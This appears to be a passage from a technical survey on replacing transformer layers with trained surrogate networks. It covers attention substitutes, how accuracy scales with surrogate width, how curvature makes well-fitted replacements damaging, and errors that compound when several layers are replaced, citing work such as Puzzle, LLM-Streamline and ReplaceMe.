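Later work on a larger model points in the same direction. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher replaced eight of the 32 attention sublayers in Mistral 7B with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that some, but not necessarily all, of them are easy to replace.

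### Substitutes that use other positions

A richer substitute for attention can take several positions as input without computing attention weights. *Rethinking Attention* (Bozic et al., 2023) explores shallow feed-forward networks as an alternative to attention layers. After training, such a network mixes positions with the same weights for every text. Attention weights depend on the text, so the same head can attend two tokens back in one sentence and twenty in another. A feed-forward network can make up for its fixed weights only through its nonlinear hidden units. It also needs a fixed maximum input length, and its first weight matrix grows with that length.

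Images suit such networks better, because a vision transformer cuts every image into the same number of patches. In *Do You Even Need Attention?*, Melas-Kyriazi (2021) replaced the attention layer of a vision transformer with a feed-forward layer applied across the patches. The resulting model classified 74.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Two comparable models with attention, ViT and DeiT, scored 77.9% and 79.9%.

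This network is a new architecture, not a surrogate, since no part of it was trained to match the activations of an existing attention layer. Its accuracy shows that a model can learn to classify images fairly well without attention. A model that learned with attention may have come to depend on it in ways that a feed-forward layer can't reproduce. But imitating one trained layer on ordinary inputs might also be easier than learning the whole task without attention.

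*DifFRACT* (2026) replaces attention differently, in a transformer that generates images from text. It aims to trace how features in one part of the model affect features in another, which is easier when attention is linear. The method runs the original model once, stores every attention weight, and then runs the model again with those weights fixed in the first sixteen blocks. The attention output is still a weighted sum of values, but the weights are now constants. Each value is a linear function of the normalised vector at its position (plus a constant), so the attention output is also linear in those vectors.

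*DifFRACT* takes the attention weights from the original model, so the surrogate doesn't have to imitate how the layer chooses which positions to use. It only has to compute what to take from those positions, and that computation is already linear in the original layer. Apart from normalisation, all the nonlinearity of attention comes from using queries, keys and the softmax to choose the weights.

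The replacement is valid only near the input that the weights came from. Each new prompt requires another run of the original attention, so the method saves no computation. The method also stores the difference between the original output and the replacement's output and adds it back, so the two agree on the stored input to floating-point precision. Because this correction guarantees the agreement, it doesn't show how well attention can be imitated.

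### Could one head replace thirty-two?

The Llama surrogate has to compute its own attention weights, and it has only one head. The original layer has 32 heads, so it can use 32 different sets of weights at each position. Each of those heads returns a weighted sum 64 numbers long, for a total of 2,048 numbers. The surrogate's head returns one weighted sum 128 numbers long.

A simplified example illustrates what this restriction can cost. Suppose that a layer has two heads. One attends to the previous token, with vector $x_p$, and multiplies it by a matrix $A$. The other attends to the subject of the sentence, with vector $x_s$, and multiplies it by a matrix $B$. Together they produce

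$$x_p A + x_s B$$

A single head could give each of the two tokens a weight of one half and use the matrix $2(A + B)$. If $A$ and $B$ each have rank 64, a head of width 128 is wide enough to represent this matrix. Its output would be

$$x_p A + x_s B + x_p B + x_s A$$

The last two terms are unwanted, and they vanish only if $B$ maps the contents of previous tokens to zero and $A$ does the same for the contents of subjects. The following feed-forward sublayer might remove some of their effect. But with equal weights, swapping the contents of $x_p$ and $x_s$ would leave the head's output unchanged, so no computation on that output could recover which token was which. Unequal weights would preserve some of the distinction but would weaken the information from one of the tokens.

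A one-head surrogate could still fit a 32-head layer well for several reasons. The original heads might mostly attend to the same tokens on ordinary text, or read such different features that the unwanted terms are small. Attention might contribute only a small part of the layer's update. Or the current vector might already contain most of the information the heads would retrieve, as the linear maps in GPT-2 suggest for later layers. In that case, the feed-forward sublayer, which has 96% of the surrogate's parameters, could predict much of the attention output without using the head.

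Only the first of these explanations would mean that the original heads are largely interchangeable. Even then, the finding would apply only to average behaviour on the training text. Suppose one of the 32 heads copies a name from earlier in the text on 1% of tokens. A surrogate that ignored this could still have a high average cosine, although the head might be essential on those tokens.

An imperfect score is just as hard to interpret. The Llama surrogate doesn't reach 100% KL recovery, but this doesn't show that the layer needs more than one attention head, because the surrogate also has only half as many feed-forward hidden units as the layer.

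A few more surrogates would separate these possibilities. Training the same network without its attention head would show how much the head contributes. If the score hardly changed, the surrogate's success would be evidence about how much context the stream already contains, but weak evidence about the 32 heads. Training versions with two, four and eight heads but the same total number of attention parameters would test whether separate sets of weights matter. Using the attention sublayer's output as the target, instead of the whole layer's, would prevent accurate imitation of the feed-forward part from hiding poor imitation of attention.

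The test text also matters. A single head should have the most trouble on tokens where the original heads attend to different places. Scoring those tokens separately would test whether it can replace the original heads better than an average over 100 million tokens of ordinary web text.

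## How does accuracy depend on the size of the surrogate and of the model?

Larger surrogates fit better, but in Whipp's tests on small models, doubling the surrogate's parameters removed only about an eighth of the remaining error. There is little evidence on whether larger models' layers are easier to imitate, and the results are mixed.

The two surrogates in *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* differ in their own size, the size of the layer they imitate and the size of the whole model. The Llama surrogate has 80 times as many parameters as the one for the small GPT-2 (26.2 million against about 330,000), yet its scores are lower, with a cosine of 0.937 against 0.972 and a KL recovery of 74% against 94%. These results can't isolate the effect of surrogate size, because the Llama layer is also 77 times as large as the GPT-2 layer, and the whole model is 43 times as large. The small GPT-2 was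 also trained on only 10 million tokens of text, so its layers may have learned something simpler.

Plotting accuracy against surrogate size requires several surrogates of different sizes, all trained to imitate the same layer on the same data. Curves from layers of different widths are easier to compare if the surrogate's size is expressed as a share of the layer's. A linear map, for instance, is about an eighth the size of an ordinary feed-forward sublayer at any width.

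### Four surrogates of the same sublayer

Whipp fitted surrogates of four sizes to each of four feed-forward sublayers. The smallest is the exact linear map. The next adds 16 products of weighted sums of the input, which increase the parameter count by only 6%. The third has two linear maps with a GELU between them and 768 hidden units, so it has exactly twice as many parameters as the linear map. The last has the same two-layer form, with products added to both maps.

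| Sublayer | Linear, 0.59M parameters | Linear with products, 0.63M | Two layers, 1.18M | Two layers with products, 1.26M | Share of remaining error removed by going from 0.59M to 1.18M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, second | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 13% |
| GPT-2, eleventh | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 12% |
| llama-160m, second | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 14% |
| llama-160m, eleventh | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 | 0.588 | 12% |

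The increases in R² range from 0.006 to 0.081, but they are almost the same as a share of the error that the linear map leaves. With only four sublayers, all of width 768, this similarity could be a coincidence.

For GPT-2 there is one more point on the curve. The two-layer surrogate has the same form as GPT-2's own sublayer, with 768 hidden units instead of 3,072. A surrogate with 3,072 units could therefore reach zero error, because the original weights are one solution. For the eleventh sublayer, the curve of unexplained variance runs like this:

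- With no weights at all, predicting the average output leaves all of the variance unexplained.
- At an eighth of the sublayer's size, the linear map leaves 26%.
- At a quarter of its size, the two-layer surrogate leaves 23%.
- At full size, the best surrogate leaves nothing.

The error drops steeply as the surrogate grows, almost levels off, and then has to fall to zero somewhere between a quarter of the sublayer's size and its full size. Whipp tested no surrogates larger than a quarter of the sublayer's size, so it is unclear whether the remaining 23% disappears gradually as hidden units are added or mostly persists until the surrogate is nearly as wide as the original. An engineer would want to know, because if it disappears gradually, a surrogate half the original size could be quite accurate.

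The two-layer surrogate also differs from the linear map in more than size. A surrogate has to include something nonlinear to beat the linear ceiling. Whipp credits the improvement to the extra hidden layer and notes that adding products to the two-layer surrogate gained almost nothing. But he has no two-layer surrogates of other widths, so he can't separate the benefit of having a hidden layer from the benefit of having 768 units in it.

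The type of parameter can matter more than the number. In llama-160m's second sublayer, adding about 38,000 parameters for products raised R² by 0.073, while adding about 590,000 for a hidden layer raised it by 0.081. In the other three sublayers, the products raised R² much less than the hidden layer did.

Doubling the size also helped in the replacement test, though not in proportion to R². The rise in perplexity shrank from 0.77 to 0.58 for GPT-2's second sublayer, from 4.70 to 4.50 for its eleventh, and from 16.21 to 13.83 for llama-160m's second. After healing, the difference between the two surrogates grew to about 10 points in GPT-2's second sublayer and 16 in its eleventh, but shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5 in llama-160m's second. In GPT-2's second sublayer, the healed linear map was 13.8 points behind the equally trained original, while the two-layer surrogate was only 3.5 points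 behind. Whipp interprets this gap as a measure of capacity. But it measures how much each network can learn about Wikipedia text in 200 further steps, which can differ from how well a network of that size can imitate the sublayer.

In TinyLlama, the two-layer surrogates reached R² values of 0.09 and 0.25, compared with linear ceilings of 0.04 to 0.07. The shortage of training data in this case lowers the linear scores, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of size.

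### A proposed law for width

With more points, one could ask whether the error follows a simple formula. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, assume that the expected squared error of the best approximation with $w$ hidden units is

$$\varepsilon(w) \approx C\, w^{-a}, \qquad a = \frac{3}{d_{\mathrm{int}}}$$

Here $C$ is larger for layers that are harder to approximate. The intrinsic dimension $d_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the number of directions in which the layer's input vectors vary locally, and it can be far smaller than the model's width.

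The form comes from approximation theory. Suppose the inputs fill a region with $d_{\mathrm{int}}$ dimensions and each hidden unit covers one small cell. With $w$ cells, the side of each is proportional to $w^{-1/d_{\mathrm{int}}}$. If the error within a cell shrinks as the third power of its side, the total error shrinks as $w^{-3/d_{\mathrm{int}}}$. The paper fixes the 3, which describes how smooth the function is assumed to be.

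Take an intrinsic dimension of 12, so that $a = 0.25$. Doubling the width multiplies the error by $2^{-0.25} = 0.84$. Halving the error requires $2^{4} = 16$ times the width. The cost of accuracy rises very quickly with the intrinsic dimension:

| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent $a$ | Error left after doubling the width | Width needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 2 times |
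| 6 | 0.5 | 71% | 4 times |
| 12 | 0.25 | 84% | 16 times |
| 15 | 0.2 | 87% | 32 times |
| 30 | 0.1 | 93% | 1,024 times |

When Whipp's surrogate doubled in size, about 87% of the error remained, which would match an intrinsic dimension of 15. This is weak evidence for that dimension, because his smaller surrogate is a linear map, not a narrower version of the larger one.

The formula can't hold at every width. It always gives an error above zero, but a surrogate of GPT-2's sublayer can reach zero error at 3,072 hidden units. If the eleventh sublayer followed the formula with $a = 0.2$ from 768 units upwards, a surrogate with 3,072 units would still leave 18% of the variance unexplained. The formula could at best describe surrogates much narrower than the layer they imitate.

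Mudarisov and colleagues assume this form without deriving it for trained layers, and call it "an ansatz for Transformer FFNs, not a theorem about their learned functions". They also say that a direct test would fit error–width curves for individual layers, and that their experiments don't do this.

They use the law to decide how wide each feed-forward sublayer should be when the total width is fixed. If all layers share the same exponent and matter equally to the final loss, the best width is proportional to $C^{1/(a+1)}$. With $a = 0.25$, a layer that is four times as hard to approximate should get about three times the width. They can't observe $C$, so they substitute a measure of how much the sublayer rearranges the vectors passing through it. In five paired training runs with 440 million parameters, the best of these schedules improved validation loss over uniform width by more than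 a hand-designed taper did. This is good evidence that layers benefit from different widths, but only weak evidence for the power law, because many other rules would also have moved width towards the same layers.

One could test the law on GPT-2 by training two-layer surrogates with 96, 192, 384, 768, 1,536 and 3,072 hidden units on the same activations and plotting error against width, both on logarithmic scales. If the law holds, the points should fall on a straight line with slope $-a$. The widest surrogate would also provide a check on the training procedure, since its remaining error would have to come from poor optimisation or too little data.

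### Substitutes of many widths in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA trained substitutes of many sizes for every layer of a much larger model, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. For each feed-forward sublayer, they trained substitutes with about 87%, 75%, 50%, 25%, 20% and 10% of the original hidden width, as well as a single linear map. They also included the options of keeping the original sublayer or deleting it. Each substitute learned independently from the original model's activations on about a billion tokens of text.

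The training loss was the squared error divided by the squared size of the original output. If that output includes the residual stream, as a whole layer's output normally does, even deleting the layer could give a low loss. The replacement test was therefore more informative for choosing between substitutes. The developers inserted one substitute at a time into the original model and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

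Plotting these measurements against width would give a damage curve for each of the 80 layers. If damage is proportional to squared error, as Mudarisov and colleagues assume, each curve would have the same exponent as the error itself. Bercovich and colleagues instead added up the scores of candidate combinations and searched for the one with the least total damage within set limits on memory and speed.

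In the resulting 51-billion-parameter model, layers 16 to 42 kept their full computation, and most of the savings came from layers 0 to 15 and 45 to 70. Including intermediate sizes among the options also improved accuracy. Before any further training, the assembled model scored 78.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while a model assembled only by deleting sublayers scored 75.4. The original model scored 81.7.

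A layer may have kept its full width even if it is easy to imitate, because the replacement test also reflects how sensitive later layers are to an error at that point, and the search balances damage against running time on a particular GPU. The developers started the narrower substitutes from the original weights and removed the hidden units that contributed least to the output before training. A curve based on these substitutes would therefore partly describe how well the layer tolerates pruning, and surrogates trained from new weights might follow a different curve.

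The measure that Mudarisov and colleagues use mostly assigns more width to early layers, yet early layers are among those that the NVIDIA search could cut. The two results come from different models and methods, but they needn't conflict, because a layer may need more hidden units to learn its function during training than to carry it out afterwards.

At Llama 70B's width of 8,192, a linear map has 67 million parameters, and a feed-forward sublayer cut to 10% of its hidden width has about 70 million. Comparing the two substitutes' scores layer by layer would show what nonlinearity adds at nearly the same size.

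### Why training may need more parameters than use

There may be weights that let a small network imitate a layer well, even if gradient descent can't find them. Extra parameters can make the search easier even if the final network doesn't need them.

Whipp found that on GPT-2's second sublayer, his surrogate with products reached the best R² a linear map can achieve in about 3,000 steps, while the plain linear map needed about 50,000. The products added only 0.002 to the final R², so their main benefit was to make the surrogate easier to train.

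Oh, Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact*, use the idea deliberately. They remove a run of consecutive layers from a language model and train what remains of that run to reproduce the whole run's output. During training they replace each weight matrix $P$ with

$$D\,(P + W)$$

where $W$ has the same shape as $P$ and $D$ is a square matrix. $W$ starts at zero and $D$ at the identity, so the layer initially behaves as before. For a square matrix, this triples the number of parameters. After training, the developers multiply the matrices out into a single matrix $\hat P$ of the original size, so the finished model needs no extra memory or computation.

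The larger version can't represent any linear map that $P$ alone couldn't. What changes is the route that training takes. Under ordinary gradient descent in very small steps, $P$ would move in the direction $-G$, where $G$ is the gradient of the loss. With $M = P + W$, the combined matrix moves according to

$$\frac{d\hat P}{dt} = -\,DD^\top G \;-\; G\,M^\top M$$

If the matrices were single numbers, the speed would be $(D^2 + M^2)$ times the usual speed. With $D = 1$, a weight of 2 would move five times as fast as usual and a weight of 0.1 only 1% faster. Training therefore moves fastest along directions that the weights already amplify.

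The method also adds a temporary nonlinearity between the two factors. It grows from zero during a short warm-up, then fades until that part of the layer is exactly linear again. While it is active, the network can represent functions that the finished version can't, so the last stage of training has to fit the result back into the compact form.

Oh and colleagues report gains of up to 5.5 points over strong recovery methods on reasoning benchmarks after pruning 25% of the model, and up to 8.4 points after pruning 50%. They caution that the formula above doesn't cover the optimiser they use or the temporary nonlinearity. They start from a pretrained layer and don't test whether the same technique would help a small surrogate that starts from random weights.

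A trained surrogate's error is only an upper limit on the lowest error possible at its size. The linear map is the exception, because researchers can compute the best one exactly. If small surrogates are harder to train than large ones, a curve of measured error against size will exaggerate how much accuracy depends on size.

### Do larger models have simpler layers?

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026, preprint) reports that a small linear approximation works better in larger models. The paper studies steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards some property, such as positive sentiment. The approximation is meant to predict how strongly the same small push, applied at each layer in turn, would affect the output.

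For a given prompt, they hold the vectors at all earlier positions fixed and consider only the last token's vector. At each layer they estimate the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. They then compress the Jacobians to 32 dimensions, one of which is the steering direction, and multiply them together to predict the effect on the final layer. They average these predictions over prompts to get a curve with one predicted effect per layer, and compare it with the curve they get by adding the steering vector in the full model.

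| Model | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The averages cover ten classification tasks and three random seeds. Agreement is nearly perfect in the largest model, even though 32 dimensions are a smaller share of its width. But three models from one family are little evidence for a "scaling principle", and most of the improvement comes between the second and third models. The trend also didn't hold for every task, since the approximation was already accurate for some tasks in the smaller models.

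The approximation that Nettasinghe and Joseph call a surrogate predicts how the final output responds to a small change, using new matrices for each prompt. The layer surrogates that Whipp and others train have to predict a layer's entire output with one set of weights for all text.

The function $x^2$ is almost linear over small changes in $x$ but not over a wide range. For $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line is flat, with an R² of zero. Yet near $x = 0.5$ the slope is 1, so a straight line predicts that raising $x$ by 0.01 will raise $x^2$ by 0.01, close to the true increase of 0.0101. A layer can likewise respond almost linearly to small changes on every prompt while no single linear map fits its outputs across prompts. The correlations are also easy to score well on, because they compare only the shape of a curve with 12 to 36 points and ignore its scale.

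Results for layer surrogates don't show a clear trend with model size. Balogh could replace any one feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 Large with a linear map with little harm to the model, but some replacements in the larger Pythia-2.8B were disastrous. TinyLlama's sublayers had very low linear ceilings, partly because there was too little data. These models also differ in architecture and training text. A better test would measure every layer's linear ceiling in several sizes of one model family, increasing the number of training rows in proportion to the width. Matching the 12,000 rows that Whipp used for fitting at width 768 would take 40,000 rows at width 2,560.

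### Surrogate size as a measure of complexity

A layer that needs a large surrogate may be doing something complicated. There is a precedent for this inference in neuroscience. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained networks to reproduce the behaviour of detailed computer simulations of cortical neurons. For one type of pyramidal cell, they needed a convolutional network with five to eight layers. When they removed only the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

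The second result is more convincing because it compares two versions of the same target. The number of layers needed partly reflects the kind of network chosen for the imitation, but the comparison shows that the receptor accounts for much of the difficulty. A researcher could run a similar test on a transformer by removing the Swish function from a gated sublayer, recording the sublayer's new outputs for the same inputs, and measuring how much smaller an adequate surrogate can be.

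An absolute measure would first need a definition of "adequate". Whipp's effective rank comes close to such a measure for linear maps, counting a map as adequate if it reaches 90% of the full map's R². By this standard, GPT-2's third sublayer is far simpler than Pythia-160m's first, because it needs only a rank-one map, with about 2,300 parameters including the bias, while Pythia's needs 376 directions. But the linear map predicts a typical output coordinate well only in Pythia's sublayer. If "adequate" meant predicting half the variance of a typical coordinate, a linear map would be enough for Pythia's sublayer, and GPT-2's would need something larger.

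The answer also depends on what the surrogate is made of. A single product unit can multiply two inputs exactly, whereas a network of ReLU units needs more and more of them to approximate the product more closely. If we required an R² of 0.47 for llama-160m's second sublayer, the smallest of Whipp's surrogates to qualify would have 0.63 million parameters with products allowed and 1.18 million without them. Judged by surrogate size, the same sublayer would seem nearly twice as complex when products weren't allowed.

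Training failures can make a layer seem more complex than it is, because the researcher moves on to a larger surrogate when gradient descent misses a good small one. Whipp's undertrained linear map could have led to this mistake. Using the same procedure for every layer doesn't fully solve this, because some layers have worse-conditioned inputs, which make their surrogates harder to train even if the layers are no more complex.

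Researchers could estimate the size of this error with targets of known complexity. They could build a network with 200 hidden units, feed it the activations recorded from a real layer, and train surrogates of different widths on its outputs. If a surrogate needed 800 units to imitate this network, a similar result for a real layer would be due more to the training procedure than to the layer's complexity.

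## Why can a close fit still damage the model?

A surrogate can fit a layer closely and still damage the model because R² weights errors only by their size, while the later layers are much more sensitive to some errors than to others of the same size. Replacing several layers makes the damage worse, since errors accumulate and each surrogate receives inputs that differ from the ones it was trained on.

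### How an error changes the loss

Suppose a layer returns the vector $y$ at some position and its surrogate returns $y + e$. Let $L(y)$ be the model's prediction loss as a function of that vector, with everything else held fixed. To find the effect of the error, move from $y$ to $y + e$ in a straight line and write $\ell(t) = L(y + te)$. At $t = 0$ the first derivative of $\ell$ is $g \cdot e$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and the second derivative is $e^\top H e$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. Taylor's formula then gives, for small errors,

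$$L(y+e) - L(y) \approx g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

Along the perpendicular directions in which $H$ is diagonal, the second term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j h_j e_j^2$, where $h_j$ is the curvature and $e_j$ is the error in direction $j$. Squared error is $\sum_j e_j^2$, so it gives every direction the same weight.

If we ignore the gradient term, an error with a squared size of 0.01 raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ when it lies along a direction of curvature 1, and by 5 when it lies along a direction of curvature 1,000. If every token had such an error, perplexity would rise by 0.5% in the first case and about 148-fold in the second, although R² would be the same. The approximation isn't reliable for a change as large as 5, but the second error would still do much more damage.

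The gradient term $g \cdot e$ can be positive or negative. An exact least-squares map with a bias has errors that average to zero over its training data, so the gradient term also averages to zero unless the errors are correlated with the gradient. The term can still be large on individual tokens, which is one reason a surrogate sometimes improves a prediction.

The gradient term disappears if we measure damage by the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. This divergence is zero when $e = 0$ and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. For the prediction at the same position, what remains is

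$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J\, e$$

where $p$ holds the original next-token probabilities and $J$ is the Jacobian of the model's final scores, before the softmax, with respect to $y$. The Jacobian describes how much the later layers amplify each error. The middle matrix describes how much a change in the scores changes the prediction. If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, this second factor is $q(1-q)$. It is 0.25 when the two are equally likely and 0.0099 when the model is 99% sure, so the same change in scores costs about 25 times as much in the uncertain case. This may be part of the reason why a few tokens account for most of the damage in Balogh's experiments.

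A layer's depth also matters, because each later sublayer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. Normalisation divides an error by the length of the stream, so if the stream is twice as long, the same error has half the effect and does about a quarter of the damage. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the stream grows with depth in pre-norm models. An error of a given size should therefore tend to do more damage in an early layer.

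### Good fits with bad consequences

In Whipp's survey, a linear map fits several sublayers well but can't safely replace them. The last column below is for the linear map plus his 16 products of weighted sums.

| Feed-forward sublayer | Linear ceiling | Rise in perplexity, linear map | Rise in perplexity, with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, first | 0.96 | 76 | 43 |
| llama-160m, fourth | 0.98 | 40 | 12 |
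| Pythia-160m, second | 0.45 | 63 | 33 |
| Pythia-160m, third | 0.66 | 56 | 27 |

A poor fit can also do fairly little damage. In TinyLlama, where the linear ceilings were only 0.04 to 0.07, Whipp found that replacing a sublayer raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. The first sublayer of GPT-2 has a lower ceiling than llama-160m's (0.79), but replacing it adds only 2.6 points. Whipp concludes that early sublayers are often critical regardless of how well a linear map fits them, and that how critical they are depends on the model.

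The first sublayer of llama-160m is the clearest case. Adding the products raised R² by only 0.002, about a twentieth of the variance that the linear map had left unexplained. If the model's original perplexity was about 41, as in Whipp's other tests, the linear map increased the average loss by 1.05 and the version with products by 0.72, so this small improvement in fit removed about a third of the damage. The products also helped on *Moby-Dick*, where they reduced the rise in perplexity from 72 points to 40, so the result isn't limited to Wikipedia text.

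The products must have corrected errors that raised the loss by an unusually large amount for their size. These errors could lie along a few directions of high curvature or occur on a few tokens where the model is sensitive to any error. Whipp's averages are consistent with both explanations. Comparing the loss token by token, with and without the products, would show whether the improvement is concentrated in a small part of the text.

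A few dominant output directions can also produce a high R², as in GPT-2's third sublayer. This probably applies to llama-160m's fourth sublayer, which Whipp lists among such cases, but not to its first sublayer, where the linear map predicts most coordinates fairly well.

Salfati's projections of GPT-2's residual stream show that removing low-variance directions can badly damage the model. Keeping only eight directions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, with about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. In Mistral 7B, he compared the 128 directions of largest variance in a middle layer with the 128 most closely correlated with the last layer's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%, so variance was almost useless for identifying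 the directions most closely related to the final output.

### Fine-tuning can hide the damage

Whipp also compared models containing surrogates with an original given the same fine-tuning, and the results show that fine-tuning may repair little of the damage. With a linear map in place of llama-160m's second sublayer, fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 35.5. With the original sublayer, it lowered perplexity from 41.2 to 25.2. The altered model's perplexity was therefore 39% higher than the original's before fine-tuning and 41% higher after it.

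Whipp didn't run this control on llama-160m's first sublayer, so it's unclear how much of the 76-point increase there would survive a fair comparison.

### Replacing several layers

Salfati's most successful replacement substituted a linear map of rank 773 for Mistral 7B's entire last layer. The map has 6.3 million parameters, compared with the layer's 218 million. It raised perplexity by 1.71 points, or about 15% if the base was the 11.3 that he gives elsewhere. Skipping only the layer's feed-forward sublayer raised perplexity by 3.05 points, and replacing that sublayer's output with its average raised it by 4.51. The linear map therefore preserves much of what the layer adds for individual tokens, although the layer is only 3% of the model.

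When Salfati replaced five layers one after another, R² fell from 0.94 for the first replacement to 0.60 for the fifth, and perplexity rose by 151 points. He doesn't specify the model, but the increase would be about fourfold in GPT-2 and fourteenfold in Mistral.

Salfati attributes the failure to two mechanisms. Errors add up along the residual stream, and each replacement changes the inputs that later surrogates receive. Let $x_n$ be the stream entering layer $n$ in the original model, $\hat x_n$ the stream in the altered model, and $\delta_n$ the difference between them. If $f_n$ is the layer's update and $g_n$ is the surrogate's prediction of it, then

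$$\delta_{n+1} = \delta_n + \big[g_n(\hat x_n) - g_n(x_n)\big] + \big[g_n(x_n) - f_n(x_n)\big]$$

The residual stream carries the first term forward unchanged. The middle term is the change in the surrogate's output caused by the shift in its input. The last term is the surrogate's new error on the original activations, which R² normally measures.

For a linear surrogate with weight matrix $W_n$, the middle term is $\delta_n W_n$. It can be large because least squares may assign large weights to directions in which the original inputs hardly varied. These weights have little effect on the original activations, but they amplify any earlier error that pushes the stream in those directions. Suppose each of five surrogates adds a new error with a squared size of 1, in a direction unrelated to the earlier errors. If the middle term is zero, the total squared error after five layers is 5. If each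 surrogate also multiplies the length of the inherited error by 1.5, the total is about 45.

The fall in Salfati's R² from 0.94 to 0.60 may not be due to shifted inputs. In Mistral 7B, his maps have an R² of 0.93 in the last layer but only 0.64 six layers earlier, with the rest of the model intact. If he began with Mistral's last layer and worked backwards, the fall could simply reflect the lower linearity of the earlier layers. Their inputs would also have been unaltered, because every replacement came after them. In GPT-2, all the layers start at about 0.95, so a similar fall there would be good evidence of a shift. Scoring each surrogate on both the original and the altered activations would show whether shifted inputs caused the fall.

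There is clearer evidence that replacing several layers together can do more damage than the sum of the losses from replacing each one alone. In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) replaced layers of image-recognition transformers with linear maps and trained a new classifier on top each time. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, DINO-B scored 87.5%. Replacing the second layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and replacing the fourth by 1.4, but replacing both lowered it by 3.3. On the larger ImageNet collection, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.4% with one linear layer, 70.8% with two and 61.0% with three. Balogh found the same pattern in language modelling, where linearising twelve feed-forward sublayers together did far more damage than the results of linearising each one alone would suggest.

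An obvious remedy is to fit the surrogates in order. After inserting the first, one runs the text through the altered model, records the inputs the second layer now receives, and fits the second surrogate to those. The choice of target then matters, since it can be either the original layer's output for the altered input or the unaltered model's activation at that point for the same token.

For example, if the stream holds a single number, the first surrogate might return 90% of the correct value, and the next layer might double its input. A second surrogate trained on the first kind of target learns to multiply by 2 and passes on the 10% error, while one trained on the second kind learns to multiply by 2.22 and removes the error. This correction works only because the error is predictable from the altered input. If the first surrogate had erased the difference between two tokens, a later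 surrogate that receives only the altered stream at that position could not restore it.

The corrective target is therefore better for compression but a poor choice for studying a layer, since the layer multiplies by 2, not 2.22. Fitting in order also takes longer, because researchers can't train the surrogates in parallel and have to refit the later ones whenever an earlier one changes. Salfati doesn't say whether he refitted his maps after each replacement, so his result doesn't show whether this remedy would have worked.

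### One surrogate for a run of layers

Another approach is to replace several consecutive layers with a single surrogate that learns to map the stream before those layers directly to the stream after them. Because one surrogate covers all of these layers, no errors pass between surrogates within them.

In a method called LLM-Streamline, Chen and colleagues replaced a run of layers with a small network. They chose the run whose input and output had the highest cosine similarity, so that simply copying the input would already approximate the output well. They trained the small network to minimize squared error on 30,000 text samples. In Llama 2 7B, the replacement removed about a quarter of the parameters and made text generation about 30% faster.

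On 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the original model averaged 49.2%. Deleting layers without replacing them lowered this to 44.0%. Replacing them with an ordinary feed-forward network gave 45.8%, compared with 45.2% for a transformer layer and 44.2% for a SwiGLU network. The best replacement recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. The feed-forward network did as well as the transformer layer even though it can't move information between positions. But the replacement transformer layer was still improving when training stopped, so the comparison may understate what attention could contribute.

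The benefit of a surrogate over deletion depends heavily on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, deletion reduced average accuracy from 63.2% to 36.9%, and using a transformer layer as the surrogate raised it to 57.1%. In Llama 2 13B, average accuracy was 54.5% with deletion and 53.2% with the feed-forward surrogate. The surrogate's average was lower only because it scored 27 points below deletion on one small benchmark of ambiguous pronouns.

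Chen and colleagues also question accuracy as a measure, because a damaged model can guess correctly where the original was wrong. Their alternative, "stability", is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, with more weight on questions where the original was more confident. In Llama 2 13B, the surrogate's stability was 84.9%, compared with 81.1% for deletion.

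Compression damages arithmetic much more than it lowers multiple-choice scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B scored 16.5% originally and about 2% after compression, with or without a surrogate. A likely reason is that the model has to write out a whole solution, so small errors have many chances to spoil it, whereas a multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of a few given answers. If each token had a 2% chance of spoiling the solution, only about 13% of 100-token solutions would be unspoiled.

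Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, use a linear map that adds no parameters. Let $Y$ be the stream after attention in the last layer before the run, $M$ the feed-forward output in the same layer, and $Z$ the original stream after the run. They look for a matrix $T$ such that

$$MT + Y \approx Z$$

The feed-forward sublayer ends by multiplying by a matrix $W_2$, so $W_2T$ can replace $W_2$ and the run can be deleted. If $T$ is the identity, the method simply deletes the run. The surrogate is more restricted than a full linear map of the stream, because $T$ acts only on the feed-forward output while $Y$ passes through unchanged.

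Both groups tested Llama 2 7B with about a quarter of its parameters removed, and ten of their benchmarks are the same:

| Replacement for the removed layers | Training objective | Average accuracy on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 45.3% |
| Deletion only | – | 40.9% |
| Folded linear map | Squared error | 40.7% |
| Folded linear map | Cosine similarity | 41.9% |
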